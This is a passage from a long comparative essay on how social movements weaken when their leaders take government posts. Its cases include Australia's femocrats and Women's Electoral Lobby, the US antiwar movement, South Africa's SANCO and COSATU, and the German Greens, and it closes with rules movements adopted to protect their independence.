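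WEL had kept the demand alive for twelve years, and Summers could put it to the people writing the policy. She probably did not win it alone, because the unions had accepted wage restraint in return for better public services, and Labor wanted women's votes. She also had opponents in the government. Peter Walsh, who became finance minister that December, argued that feminists preferred public services to cash payments for the poor because the services gave people like themselves jobs. The number of places the federal government supported still grew several-fold over the next decade.

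Summers's office also ran the women's budget statement, which began in 1984 and required departments to report what their spending did for women. This gave the office a reason to question departments that had assumed their programmes served men and women equally. But a department could report its effect on women accurately without changing its programmes.

### Accounts by people who were there

Hester Eisenstein, an American scholar who worked as a femocrat in New South Wales in the 1980s, interviewed other femocrats for her book *Inside Agitators* (1996). She attributes their success partly to the Labor Party and partly to Australians' long-standing expectation that the state will solve social problems. She also describes the strain of answering to both a department and a movement. The title of Summers's 1986 essay, "Mandarins or Missionaries", refers to this strain, since feminists outside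 government suspected femocrats of becoming mandarins while their public service colleagues saw them as missionaries.

Sawer, a political scientist, disputes the common picture of WEL as the moderate organization that led feminists into the state. Reid, Dowse, Summers and the historian Lyndall Ryan had all been founding members of Women's Liberation. Women's Liberation groups had largely faded by the early 1980s, but the movement is a poor example of one that stayed out of government, because it had supplied some of the best-known officials.

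All three authors sympathized with the femocrats, and two of them had held such jobs. Gail Radford, Sawer's main collaborator on WEL's history, ran equal employment opportunity for the federal public service for 15 years. These authors knew how the work was done, but they probably had less contact with women who drifted away from the movement in disappointment.

### Feminists inside the American government

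For *The Women's Movement Inside and Outside the State* (2010), Banaszak interviewed about forty feminists who had held high federal posts since the 1960s, and found that a small network of officials had helped create the American women's movement. She disputes the usual account that activists worked from outside against a hostile state. Bereni's review of the book, *The Unobtrusive Action of Femocrats* (2011), summarizes how the officials did it. Several of the women met through the Presidential Commission on the Status of Women, which began work in 1961. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned sex discrimination in employment, they wanted the government to enforce the ban. They used their contacts and inside information to help start the National Organization for Women in 1966, and discreetly supported some of the first discrimination cases.

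In Australia, the feminist movement came first and some of its members later became officials. The American officials Banaszak studied were in government before there was a mass movement, so their jobs could not have deprived it of leaders. A third of the women she interviewed said they sought radical change. Under Ronald Reagan, whose administration attacked abortion rights and workplace equality measures, some of them set aside the most closely watched issues for a time and worked on others. They sometimes gave outside groups the arguments to defeat policies that the officials themselves were supposed to defend.

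Banaszak's research is good evidence that government work need not moderate people's goals. It is weaker evidence of how often government work does moderate them, because Banaszak looked for officials who had been active in the movement and relied on interviews and personal archives. Women who lost interest after their first promotion were less likely to appear.

Bereni thinks Banaszak pays too much attention to individuals and too little to the offices. A women's agency can preserve feminist networks and knowledge when there is little street protest, and pass them on to the next wave. In a study of France, Bereni and Revillard (2018) argue that such agencies can produce feminist protest as well as relay it, partly by teaching their own staff to be feminists. If they are right, a base could recover more quickly where these offices survive. This depends on governments leaving the offices alone,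 which Australian governments often did not do.

### The state feminism project

Political scientists call the work of such offices on behalf of women's movements "state feminism". The largest comparative study of it, by the Research Network on Gender Politics and the State (RNGS), examined policy debates in 13 Western European and North American countries from the 1970s to the early 2000s. The debates concerned job training, abortion, prostitution, political representation and, in each country, one major national issue that was not specifically about women. *The Politics of State Feminism* (2010), by Dorothy McBride and Amy Mazur, brought the results together.

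For each of the 130 debates in the data set, researchers recorded what women's movements wanted, what the women's agency did, and whether the state accepted the movement's demands and let its representatives take part. They coded 22 debates twice to check consistency, and agreement between coders was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They judged debates separately instead of giving each country one score because a country's agency might be active on job training but silent on abortion.

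Women's movements won a good deal in these countries, usually without an agency's help. RNGS's *Applications to Non-Western Countries* reproduces McBride and Mazur's conclusion that agencies "may help from time to time" but "are not necessary". McBride and Mazur describe agencies as a back-up that made the difference when conditions were unfavourable, such as when the governing majority was unsympathetic. Most agencies supported movement goals, and they rarely worked to bury them. In a minority of debates the agencies were merely symbolic. Neither a larger staff nor a left-wing government reliably made an agency more effective.

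This finding makes it harder for a movement to decide whether to send its people into government, because agencies matter most under governments that do not share the movement's aims, and those governments have the most reason to weaken the agencies.

The 13 countries did not include Australia, so the project cannot show whether the femocrats were more effective than officials elsewhere. It is also less informative about the base than about policy. The researchers wanted to measure how many women supported the movement or might join it, but comparable opinion polls did not exist for every period. In France, the results of an international survey and a reputable national one differed by as much as 20%. The researchers dropped this measure and kept their records of activism, such as protests and new organizations. In a later article, Mazur, McBride and Season Hoard used the project's data to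 compare how far movements mobilized and how far they entered institutions. Roth (2016) calls this approach rigorous in *Contribution to Dialogue on ‘The Systematic Study of Women’s Movements’*.

### Violence against women in 70 countries

Htun and Weldon (2012), in *The Civic Origins of Progressive Policy Change*, asked why some governments did much more than others about violence against women. They scored policies in 70 countries in 1975, 1985, 1995 and 2005, counting measures such as legal reform, services for victims and training for police and other professionals. They compared the scores with the strength of each country's autonomous feminist movement, one that did not belong to a party, a union or the state.

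Independent feminist movements accounted for the differences in policy on violence against women better than national wealth, left-wing parties or the number of women in government. Htun and Weldon explain that independence matters on this issue because parties and unions tend to treat it as secondary to their main work, while a feminist organization can put it first. They also found that movements had a lasting effect through international agreements, which activists could use to press their own governments.

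Australia's first women's refuges fit this pattern. In March 1974 Summers and other Women's Liberation members broke into two empty houses in Sydney and opened a refuge called Elsie. It had no government money at first, but federal grants followed within about a year. Similar refuges opened in other cities.

Part of the relationship may run the other way, since government-funded refuges also give feminists places to meet and organize. The study treats the strength of a movement as a cause, so it does not measure what happens to that strength once the movement's leaders take government jobs. It also doesn't show that women in government are useless. Weldon's earlier study of 36 democracies found that women's agencies did improve policy on violence, but mainly where a strong autonomous movement also existed. *New research reveals power of women's movements over the past 50 years* (Gilliard,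 2020) reports that Weldon has since built an index of feminist mobilization covering 1975 to 2015, which would be a better starting point for studying the effect of government on the base.

### Careers, grants and cuts

Some activists thought WEL had lost its edge within three years of its founding. Jan Mercer, who spent a year researching submissions for it, wrote in 1975 that it had been "eased quietly into the bureaucracy of government" and "was no longer a threat". She came to regard the year as wasted. WEL's groups were still spreading in 1974, which weakens part of her claim. But she was describing how the work had changed WEL's members, who had stopped confronting officials and started drafting papers for them, and that could happen even while the groups were spreading.

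Others accused the femocrats, who had well-paid jobs, of careerism. Critics on the left complained that they mainly improved the prospects of educated women like themselves and neglected working-class, Aboriginal and migrant women. WEL's membership partly supported this criticism. Sawer reports that 53% of the first members had a degree, rising to about three-quarters of later members, though she points out that the abolition of university fees had let many more women study. Walsh, a political opponent, dismissed equal opportunity campaigns as a source of jobs for "hairy-legged Stalinists", but his remark is not evidence of anyone's motives. An official could also benefit from a well-paid job and still secure 20,000 childcare places for other women.

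Dependence on grants did more visible damage. In 1981 Fraser's government stopped funding refuges directly and left them to the states, so refuge workers had to fight for funding again in each state. WEL also took federal funding. In 1997 it contributed to a report by Australian women's groups to the United Nations committee on discrimination against women, which criticized John Howard's conservative government. The minister responsible for women's affairs, Jocelyn Newman, said the report contained misinformation. The government promptly stopped funding the body that coordinated the groups, and in 1999 Newman ended WEL's funding.

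Pru Goward, then head of the Office of the Status of Women, had backed her minister and denied that any bill before parliament would take the handling of complaints away from the Sex Discrimination Commissioner, although such a bill had been there for more than six months. She later apologized to WEL in a private letter. WEL had campaigned to create the office, which was now helping a minister to discredit the organization. Howard's government also cut the office's budget and reduced the women's budget statement to a much shorter summary. In 2004 it moved the office out of the Prime Minister's Department, as Fraser had done.

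### What set the femocrats apart

Whitlam hired Reid as a feminist. The press release reproduced in the National Archives of Australia's *Appointment to Prime Minister's Staff* (1973) lists her activity in WEL and Women's Liberation among her qualifications, and the Victorian Government's *Elizabeth Reid AO* says the selection panel valued her commitment to women. Carter's appointees also came from a movement, but Claybrook had to run an agency full of people who did not share her aims, while the women's units hired feminists to do feminist work. Officials with this background could talk to WEL openly. The arrangement lasted only as long as ministers wanted it, as Goward's appointment showed.

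WEL also remained outside the state, and barred party members from serving as its convenors. It attacked Labor's plan for a consumption tax in 1985 and its move towards wage bargaining in individual firms in 1991, yet supported Howard on gun control. SANCO could not have opposed the ANC so freely. WEL was not fully independent, since it relied partly on a government grant, but it kept campaigning after losing the grant. In 2000 its members wore T-shirts reading "I bleed and I vote" to protest against the new sales tax on tampons.

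The femocrats did not depend on one ruling party either. Fraser demoted the central office but kept the women's units, and in 1976 his government replaced tax rebates for children with payments to mothers, a change feminists had sought. State governments had their own units, so a federal election defeat did not close them all. Still, the largest gains came under Labor, and Sawer found that 18% of WEL's members had been active in the Labor Party when they joined WEL, compared with 2% each for two smaller parties. Newman had long regarded WEL as a Labor front, even though she described herself as a founding member of its Launceston group.

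### An unharmed base or better policy

The sources document policy much better than they document the base. WEL had 47 groups in the country in 1974, and by 2004 Radford had traced only 53 that had ever existed there, so growth there seems to have nearly stopped after 1974. Sawer gives no yearly membership figures. Her survey of 2002 and 2003 had about 550 usable replies, and women who had kept in touch were probably the most likely to answer.

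The appointments are unlikely to be the main cause of this slowdown. In 1974 the federal government employed only a handful of femocrats, mostly in Canberra, so few country groups could have lost an organizer to these jobs. Women's rising employment may have mattered more. Only a minority of WEL's first members worked full-time, and many had time to volunteer. As discrimination and the shortage of childcare eased, more women took jobs and had less time to run a local group. If so, WEL's success helped to shrink its base, and would have done so even if feminists had refused the government posts.

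Meetings and marches may also be a poor measure of this movement. Some scholars see women's movements as working mainly through everyday life and relationships, according to a paper from the Australian National University. On that view, a woman who leaves WEL and argues with her employer about equal pay is still active. But nobody can count such arguments, and they could be used to explain away almost any decline in organized activity.

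Women kept protesting while femocrats were in office. In November 1983, a few weeks before Summers took up her post, hundreds of women camped outside the American-Australian intelligence base at Pine Gap in central Australia, and police arrested more than a hundred. In March 2021, tens of thousands of people marched across the country after a former political staff member said that a colleague had raped her in Parliament House. Neither protest depended on the women's units or on WEL. Two months after the 2021 marches, the conservative government revived the women's budget statement, which an earlier conservative government had dropped in 2014.

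## Why bases weaken when leaders enter government

The table compares the cases, but its third column mixes members, protests, money and website visits, so a larger percentage does not mean a worse loss.

| Movement | Route into government | What weakened | Strongest rival explanation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's civics (SANCO) | Allied party won; nine of fifteen national leaders took government posts | Grants and donations fell from R1.6m to R0.4m in a year; many branches closed | Elected councils took over the civics' role | Partial; newer groups led much of the protest from 2000 |
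| Brazil's CUT unions | Allied party won; union leaders joined the cabinet | Resistance to the 2003 pension reform | Private-sector unions lost nothing from the reform | General strike in 2017 |
| Brazil's landless movements | Allied party won; movement nominees joined land agencies | Land occupations, down 68% from 2004 to 2016 | Few new settlements, more jobs | Not by 2016 |
| Bolivia's Unity Pact | The movements' own party won | The CIDOB and CONAMAQ confederations left in late 2011; three main members remained | Members' land interests conflicted | Road blockades in 2020, after the party lost office |
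| Ecuador's CONAIE | Junior partner for under seven months in 2003 | National protest of 2004 drew little support | Leaders had split before entry | Highway blockades in 2006, mass protest in 2019 |
| Argentina's piqueteros | President appointed leaders | Protests by the unemployed, down 81% from 2004 to 2006 in one newspaper sample | Falling unemployment | Partial, under a hostile president |
| Poland's Solidarity | Its adviser became prime minister | Membership, from 15% to 6% of adults between 1990 and 1992 | Many recent members had joined for political reasons | No |
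| German Greens | Junior coalition partner | Party members, down 15% from 1998 to 2002 | General decline in party membership | Yes |
| Obama's volunteers | Party absorbed the network | Website visitors, down 87% from 2008 to 2010 | The campaign was over | Largely, for the 2012 campaign |
| Podemos | Junior coalition partner | Online votes, from 135,000 to 59,000 in six months | Pandemic; no serious rival candidate | No |
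| Aam Aadmi Party | The movement's own party won Delhi | No reliable measure; leading critics expelled | Quarrel began before the victory | No sign of it |
| Carter's advocates | Individual appointments | Lobbying skill; no measured loss of members | Support in Congress was already shrinking | Sierra Club nearly doubled by 1983 |
| Australia's Women's Electoral Lobby | Appointments to women's units | Growth of country groups, which nearly stopped after 1974 | More women had paid jobs | Large marches in 2021, outside the lobby |

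The political scientist Christian Davenport, as Dong summarizes him, lists three external causes of demobilization: lost resources, state repression and the disappearance of the problem. His five internal causes are exhaustion, factional splits, weak commitment, loss of people and rigidity. He thinks external and internal causes work only in combination. The seven causes below are narrower because they concern what happens when a movement's allies or leaders take power.

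### Experienced leaders leave

A party that takes office needs people who can chair a meeting, read a budget and bargain, and an allied movement has already trained some of them. Many leave the movement for government within a few months of each other. Their replacements know fewer members and have less practice, so branches meet less often and stop collecting dues.

If bases weaken because their organizers take government jobs, the decline should be worst where the most organizers left. It should affect every kind of activity, including protests the government would welcome. It should also continue after the allied government leaves office, because new organizers take years to train.

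Movements can weaken when their leaders join the government and they have few people to replace them. The South African National Civic Organisation (SANCO) is the best example, since it had almost nobody to promote. The unions in the Congress of South African Trade Unions (COSATU) also lost many leaders to the state, but they still struck against the government. This explanation fits Brazil's landless movement less well, because its main leaders stayed out of office and land occupations still fell by two-thirds.

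### Loyalty to friends in office

Leaders who stay in the movement may have friends in the ministries. A march would embarrass those friends and might help the opposition, so the leaders wait or negotiate in private instead of calling protests, which members rely on them to do.

Loyalty to an ally in government should suppress only protests against that government. Argentina's allied piqueteros still marched in support of the government in 2008. The restraint should also lift soon after the ally loses power. In Brazil, the CUT union federation resisted Lula's pension reform half-heartedly in 2003, yet it joined a general strike against Temer's pension and labour reforms eight months after Rousseff's removal. The comparison isn't exact, because Temer's pension plan also hit private-sector workers, which gave more unions a reason to strike.

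Nicaragua shows that a party can restrain its allies without holding national office. The Sandinistas lost the presidency in 1990 but kept close ties with unions that had once formally belonged to the party. Almeida (2010), in *Social Movement Partyism*, reports that in 1997 the party called off a general strike its unions had threatened, after negotiating concessions. Movement activity fell after the party's leader, Daniel Ortega, made a pact with the president in 1999. Almeida stresses the role of dual membership in a party and a movement, which Latin American scholars call *doble militancia*. Dual members help the two sides trust each other and plan protests together, but the party can also use these ties to call protests off.

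The Greens around Gorleben count against this explanation. They belonged to the minister's party but still blocked his trains, probably because their local groups needed neither the party's permission nor its help.

### State money and jobs

State money can restrain a movement even when its leaders dislike the government. An organization that administers public benefits attracts members who need them, so its leaders have to keep the benefits coming and become careful about whom they offend. If the money stops, the organization may shrink quickly.

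Comparing hostile groups that receive government funds with friendly groups that don't would help separate the effect of money from that of loyalty. Argentina comes closest to allowing this comparison. The antigovernment organizations that Perez studied also ran work programmes, and at least one came to rely on officials instead of roadblocks. In Jujuy, Tupac Amaru shrank after it lost its housing money, though police had also arrested its leader.

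State money does not always silence the groups that receive it. The Polo Obrero managed places in work-relief programs and still led roadblocks in 2022. In Australia, the Women's Electoral Lobby criticized the government that funded it and kept campaigning after it lost the grant.

### Official channels replace the movement's own work

A seat on a council or a contract to run a service gives activists a regular way to get things done. But they also spend more time on papers and meetings with officials, and ordinary members have less to do. If official channels are replacing protest, petitions, submissions and negotiated agreements should increase as marches decline.

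*A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (Coy and Hedeen, 2005) describes the co-optation of the American community mediation movement. The movement began in the late 1970s as an alternative to courts that its supporters considered slow, expensive and remote from local needs. Trained volunteers helped neighbours settle disputes. The movement also valued social justice and local control over how people resolved conflicts. Over the next 25 years it became closely tied to the courts it had tried to avoid.

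The model has four stages, each with several steps, that run from the courts' first engagement with the movement to their regulation of it. For example, a court might begin by referring a few disputes to a neighbourhood centre and end by deciding who may mediate there. The volunteers might still work as many hours as before, so a count of their hours would show no demobilization even though they had lost control of the work.

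Coy and Hedeen's model helps identify the steps between a friendly first meeting and a loss of autonomy. It does not show how often movements that reach the first stage go on to the last, because they built it from a single movement that was already far along in the process. They suggest that other scholars may find only parts of it useful. Holdo gives a reason to expect that movements will not always go straight from the first stage to the last. He divides dealings between elites and movements into preparation, setting terms and confrontation, and argues that elites can choose co-optation or conditional cooperation in each phase, depending on whether they need the movement's legitimacy.

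The Women's Electoral Lobby is a milder case of this weakening, in which drafting submissions replaced confrontation. The SANCO leaders in Tshwane are a counterexample, because their official channel depended on the protests they encouraged.

### Supporters feel the threat has passed

Many people join a movement because they fear the party in power. Once that party loses, they feel safer and turn to other things, even if the policy they marched against continues. This can happen even if no movement leader takes a government post. If this explains the decline, most of those who leave should be supporters of the winning party, and they should leave after elections rather than after changes in policy.

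The American movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan is the clearest test, because its main opponents lost power while the wars continued. Democrats won Congress in 2006 and the presidency in 2008, but Obama kept troops in Iraq and sent more to Afghanistan.

The political scientist Michael Heaney and the sociologist Fabio Rojas collected 5,398 surveys from antiwar demonstrators throughout this change for their paper *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011). The surveys came from 27 protests between January 2007 and December 2009, mostly in Washington, New York, Chicago and San Francisco, according to a University of Michigan release, *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011). They asked demonstrators about their party, the organizations they belonged to, their past activism, their reasons for coming and their views of the war. Heaney and Rojas also interviewed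 40 movement leaders and observed vigils, lobbying days and planning meetings.

The largest protest in the study, on 27 January 2007, drew more than 100,000 people by the researchers' count. By October 2009 protests were drawing hundreds, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by Econlib (2011). Over the whole period, the share of demonstrators who called themselves Democrats fell from about 50% to roughly 20%. Much of that drop came in Obama's first year, when the Democratic share fell from 37% in January to 19% in November and the third-party share rose from 16% to 34%. Democrats were more likely to attend if they were hostile to Republicans, and third-party members if they held radical views.

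*Party in the Street* (Heaney and Rojas, 2015) extended the research to cover 2004 to 2010, with more than 10,000 respondents according to Reason's *How Partisanship Killed the Anti-War Movement*. Democrats were more likely than other activists to reduce their participation, think Obama was managing the wars well, and move on to causes unrelated to war. Heaney and Rojas conclude that the movement demobilized after a party's victory rather than a policy victory.

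The book's concluding chapter, *Social Movements in a Polarized America* (2015), attributes the losses only partly to party loyalty, also citing burnout and the shortage of funds after the financial crisis. But the losses were disproportionately among Democrats, which burnout alone does not obviously explain. Nor had Democrats come to support the war in Afghanistan. Pew Research Center (2009) found that the share of Democrats who wanted more troops there fell from 29% to 21% between January and November 2009.

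The loss of Democratic marchers alone cannot account for the decline. If half the crowd of January 2007 were Democrats and all of them had stayed home in 2009, about 50,000 people would still have marched. Only hundreds did, so the other demonstrators had stopped coming almost as completely. Heaney and Rojas argue that the Democrats' withdrawal broke up the movement's largest coalition and left smaller, more radical groups organizing on their own. That could explain why others stopped coming, but a survey of demonstrators cannot measure this effect directly. Small rallies also attract mainly committed activists, so the shrinkage may have caused some of the change in the crowd's make-up.

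In his ZNetwork review of the book, *It's the Blind Partisanship*, the antiwar activist David Swanson thinks it is too easy on the leaders. He quotes its finding that the decline in 2007 and 2008 came largely from individuals losing interest, while the big organizations, if anything, worked harder to mobilize them. Leaders' decisions mattered more in 2009 and 2010.

Swanson's evidence against this comes from March 2007, when Democratic leaders in Congress proposed a bill that funded the war with some restrictions. Representative Barbara Lee wanted to fund only a withdrawal. The campaign group True Majority asked its members about both plans, and they preferred Lee's. MoveOn, a much larger network, asked its members only about the leaders' plan, according to Swanson because it knew they would prefer Lee's. Swanson took a side in this dispute, but the True Majority vote suggests that some supporters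 would have pushed harder if their leaders had let them. In that case, loyalty and relief were both factors well before Obama took office.

The finding may also depend on how strongly people identify with parties. Heaney and Rojas think party loyalty influenced this movement much more than it influenced protest against the Vietnam War. Warner, whose research on American protest is covered in UConn Today's *Study* (2025), also notes that the parties overlapped much more in the 1960s. More recently, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Protests Change Parties and Elections* (2020), Heaney has found that American protest changes with the president's party and can help the party out of power organize.

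Cross-country evidence on protest under allied governments is thin. Almeida studied Bolivia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Nicaragua and Uruguay, but his subject was alliances with opposition parties. In El Salvador, the former guerrilla party FMLN joined health workers' campaigns against privatization between 1999 and 2003. Its legislators marched, and its mayors helped block highways. The largest marches drew 200,000 people. Unions had failed to stop three earlier privatizations, when their ties to the party were weaker.

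Almeida argues that a party has less interest in campaigning through protest once it governs, which implies that a movement may lose an organizer of its protests when its ally wins. However, he chose countries where movements and parties had formed alliances, and he did not measure protest after the parties took power.

Poland is the main counterexample to the idea that supporters protest less after an ally's victory. Strikes and protests grew under Solidarity's own governments because their reforms threatened workers' jobs and wages.

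Econlib (2015) reports Heaney and Rojas's finding that the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that grew after Obama's election, was tied much more closely to the Republican Party than the antiwar movement was to the Democrats. Tarrow, a political scientist, credits the Tea Party with helping to elect a new group of its own candidates to Congress in 2010. Good Authority's *What happened to the antiwar movement* therefore suggests that close ties to a party can strengthen a movement as well as weaken it. But Obama, whom the Tea Party opposed, was still president, so its supporters had good reason to feel threatened.

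### Hopes are disappointed

Supporters can also leave because an ally in government has failed them. They expect land or jobs, wait, and conclude that neither voting nor marching will help. They leave angry or resigned, unlike those who leave because they feel safe. Researchers can tell the two groups apart by surveying what they think of the government. By that test, most Democrats in the antiwar movement left because they were relieved, since they were more likely than others to approve of how Obama was handling the wars.

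Disappointment better explains why Brazil's landless families demobilized. Dong reports that in March 2005 the government cut its land reform budget from 3.7 billion reais to 1.7 billion, and restored only 400 million after the movement protested. She attributes the landless movement's demobilization to repression, exhaustion and disillusionment, and that of Argentina's piqueteros largely to the government meeting some of their demands. Her contrast between cooperative piqueteros and confrontational landless workers is too sharp, because the landless movement's nominees also held government posts in Brazil.

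Disappointed members may leave an organization but keep protesting. Polish workers, for example, left Solidarity in large numbers and went on strike more.

### Organizations split over the government

When a government invites a movement to join or support it, members may disagree about whether to accept. The government can then deal with the friendly side. The movement then has two leaderships that spend their time competing for recognition, and members have trouble knowing which one to follow. If such splits are what weakens the base, the number of organizations should rise as each one shrinks, and the worst quarrels should follow offers of posts or money.

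De Vogel and Sun, in *Concessions and Protest Demobilization*, model how a split within a movement can end protest before a government has delivered anything. In the model, moderates value a promise of reform for its symbolism, while radicals value only reforms that happen. Both groups must turn out to keep a protest going, and a promise makes it harder for them to coordinate, so the government can then break it. The model concerns autocracies, and voters in a democracy can also punish a broken promise at elections. It still describes a risk for any movement whose members have different ideas of success.

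Bolivia is the clearest example of a movement dividing after its leaders entered government. The road through TIPNIS, a national park and Indigenous territory, split the Unity Pact, and rival leaderships then appeared in one organization after another. But India's anti-corruption campaign split in 2012 over whether to enter politics, before any of its leaders held office. The German Greens divided sharply over Kosovo in 1999 and still kept nearly all their members that year.

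### Leaders in posts or only an ally in power

Of the ways a base can weaken, only the loss of experienced leaders strictly requires those leaders to take government posts. Posts can strengthen loyalty to a party, as they did in Brazil, but loyalty can also restrain a movement without them, as when Nicaragua's unions held back for a party that was in opposition. Movements can get money and access to official channels from any government willing to share them, and Argentina's governments shared them even with opponents. Offers of posts can split a movement whether or not its leaders accept.

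Supporters can feel relief or disappointment when an ally, or in the American case a party they regard as their own, takes power, even if no movement leader joins the government. Heaney and Rojas's account of the antiwar movement, for example, does not depend on any activist joining the administration. If a base shrinks after its leaders enter government, the ally's victory may therefore have weakened it as much as the leaders' departure did. The two usually happen within months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. The Carter administration is a partial exception, because Carter appointed advocates whose groups had little base to lose.

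### How the cases were chosen

Most of these cases attracted researchers because something had gone wrong. Few people would write a book about a tenants' association that kept meeting as before after its secretary became a deputy minister. Features common to the known declines, such as dual office-holding, might therefore be just as common among movements that came to no harm. The cases of Australian and American advocates correct this bias only slightly, because neither group has good yearly figures for its base.

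According to Dong's summary, Davenport considers a movement demobilized if it shows any one of four signs: the organization dissolves or changes greatly, participants leave, its challenges to the authorities decline, or its ideology changes fundamentally. Almost any movement that enters government would show at least one of these signs, so a study using this definition would count it as demobilized even if its members were as active as before.

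Few cases have a comparison group, and those groups are flawed. COSATU was far richer than the civics, Poland's rival union federation had already shrunk, and the Green branches in the German states all shared a national coalition. Heaney and Rojas had a better comparison, between Democrats and other people at the same protests, because both groups faced the same wars and recession.

A stronger study would start with every organization a new government approached, including those that refused, and record their attendance and volunteering before the offers arrived. Without those records, researchers have to reconstruct the movement's best years from newspapers and the memories of people who stayed.

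## Rules that movements adopt to protect their independence

Movements have adopted rules to prevent several of these causes of decline, mostly the loss of leaders, loyalty to friends in office and dependence on state money. Few of these rules lasted unchanged once people from the movement took office.

### Bans on dual office-holding

A leader who sits in the government can't easily lead a march against it. A ban on holding office in both the movement and the government makes her choose between them.

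FEJUVE, the neighbourhood federation of El Alto, went further and barred certain groups from leading neighbourhood councils. According to the Uruguayan writer Raúl Zibechi's *Dispersing Power*, its statutes require leaders to have lived in the zone for at least two years and exclude land speculators, traders, transport workers, bakers, party leaders and former collaborators with the dictatorships. Bakers and transport workers are probably excluded because the councils argued with them over bread prices and bus fares.

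The statutes did little to stop FEJUVE's leaders from moving into government. Abel Mamani, its president, had led protests against the city's private water company, and in January 2006 he became Morales's first minister of water. The statutes didn't keep the parties out either. According to Zibechi's summary, they exclude party leaders, but ordinary party members and residents who owe a party their jobs can still stand. By 2016 the federation had split into two leaderships, each with a party behind it. Brown's small set of interviews is the main evidence on how far people obeyed the rule.

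South Africa's SANCO enforced its ban more strictly. Seekings reports that it expelled officials in Khayelitsha who took public office and refused to give up their civic posts. But a seat in parliament paid a salary and a civic post usually paid little or nothing, so most people who had to choose took the seat. SANCO dropped the ban in 1997, after it had lost most of its original national leaders. The ban may have sped up this loss, but some of the leaders would probably have left anyway, because a member of parliament has little time to run a civic.

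A movement gives up less by adopting a ban when few of its leaders have offers of office. The Women's Electoral Lobby barred party members from serving as convenors and had plenty of other volunteers to choose from. An informal ban can also leave a movement dependent on the government. In Brazil, the landless movement's top leaders refused posts, but its members relied on government credit.

### Rotation and separation in the German Greens

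The German Greens wrote their rules to prevent the drift towards oligarchy that Michels had described. In January 1983, two months before the party first won seats in the Bundestag, a party conference at Sindelfingen decided that deputies would hand over their seats after two years to candidates lower on the list. Until then the successors would work in the parliamentary offices and learn the job.

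Most of the Green deputies obeyed the rotation rule and gave up their seats in the spring of 1985, but Petra Kelly, the best known of them, refused. Joschka Fischer gave up his seat, and that December he became environment minister in the state of Hesse and Germany's first Green minister. Rotation had taken one of the party's most ambitious politicians off the opposition benches and left him free to take a more powerful post.

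Rotation also deprived the party of experience, since deputies left about when they had learned how committees worked. In 1986 the Greens allowed a full four-year term. They abandoned rotation in 1991, a few months after the western Greens lost all their seats in the Bundestag. This was seven years before the party entered national government, so coalition cannot be the reason it gave up its strictest rule.

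From the German Greens' early years, members of parliament could not sit on the party's national executive. The rule became inconvenient once the party's leaders were popular. In 2002 both leaders, Claudia Roth and Fritz Kuhn, won seats in the Bundestag and wanted to keep their party posts. A December conference vote to allow this fell just short of the required two-thirds majority, so they had to step down as leaders. In 2003 party members voted by post to let two of the six executive members hold seats, provided they were not ministers or leaders of the parliamentary group. In January 2018 delegates allowed Robert Habeck to remain a state minister for up to eight months after his election as co-leader.

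What remains of the Greens' rule still has some effect. When Habeck and his co-leader Annalena Baerbock became national ministers in December 2021, the party had to replace them, and within two months it elected leaders who did not sit in the cabinet. It is less clear that the rule protected the base. Membership fell during the Greens' first term in national government, when the rule was at its strictest, and their most powerful politician in those years was Fischer, who never led the party and, as a minister, didn't need to.

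### Training replacements

Movements train new leaders on the assumption that current ones will leave. If a movement can't stop its general secretary from going to parliament, it at least has somebody ready to take over.

COSATU, the South African union federation, considered this problem in a commission it set up in 1996 under its vice-president, Connie September. Karl von Holdt, a member of the commission, described a future in which COSATU lost members and influence, and finally its unity, as its unions moved in different political directions. The September Commission's 1997 report recommended "social unionism", in which unions take up their members' concerns outside the workplace as well as inside it, along with better education for shop stewards and better careers for union staff. It also proposed quotas to bring more women into elected leadership, which would have widened the pool of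 successors. COSATU's congress rejected the quotas in September 1997.

COSATU continued to lose leaders to political office. In 1999 its general secretary, Mbhazima Shilowa, became premier of Gauteng, and September, who had chaired the commission, entered parliament for the ANC. Shilowa's deputy, Zwelinzima Vavi, replaced him. The succession worked, in that COSATU under Vavi held strikes against the government's privatization policy in 2001 and 2002. But this is weak evidence for the commission's proposals, because Vavi had already been deputy for six years and COSATU could afford to employ potential successors until they were needed.

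SANCO's department of education was supposed to build up the organisation's branches, but Seekings describes it as paralysed. The co-ordinator of a Swedish-backed study scheme had disappeared.

Training replacements can also weaken a movement's independence. The unions launched a training institute, Ditsela, in November 1996, with considerable financial support from the Department of Labour. An organization that trains new leaders so that it can stand up to the government may ask the government to pay for the training. Learning to read a budget and chair a difficult meeting also makes those leaders more attractive to ministers as recruits.

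### Dues and other money

Movements funded by members' dues have less to lose by offending an official. Most COSATU unions replaced flat dues with a percentage of pay, so their income rose with members' earnings.

The South African National Civic Organisation (SANCO) tried to fund itself from members' dues and failed. From 1991, some of its foreign donors had pressed the civics, its local residents' associations, to live on dues. Provincial leaders in the Western Cape kept the national office's share, arguing that the national office had reserved the foreign donors for itself and should be giving money to the provinces. Shortly before SANCO's 1997 conference, the Western Cape had 72 paid-up members.

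SANCO therefore turned to business. In early 1996 it set up an investment company with R1.5 million from the insurer Liberty Life, and Moses Mayekiso, SANCO's first president, resigned from parliament to chair it. SANCO also agreed with the American insurer AIG to add compulsory insurance to the membership fee, which rose from about R6 to about R30 a year. SANCO kept at most R10 of that. By 1997 its investment company and AIG were keeping the head office open, and AIG had reportedly paid most of the R4 million cost of the national conference. Hlongwane, the president, told the delegates that "we only convene NECs [meetings of the national executive] if there is a sponsor".

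The investment company created a new conflict of interest for SANCO when it joined a bid to run the privatized water services of the town of Nelspruit, which the municipal workers' union opposed. SANCO was still poor and dependent, and it now had a commercial reason to favour the privatization that its allies were fighting.

Dues also suit some bases better than others. A higher fee would have excluded more of the poor residents SANCO spoke for.

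### Handing over part of the salary

Some movements require members in office to give up part of their pay. The rule brings in money and is meant to discourage careerists and keep representatives living more like the people who elected them.

The Greens' Sindelfingen conference let deputies keep only roughly a skilled worker's wage, with the rest of their pay going mainly to ecological projects. The party later switched to a percentage levy like those of other German parties. Podemos capped its representatives' pay at three times the minimum wage and told them to donate the remainder. In the spring of 2020, a few months after its leaders became ministers, it replaced the cap with donations on a sliding scale. The timing fits the suspicion that parties drop such rules when the rules begin to cost their leaders significant money.

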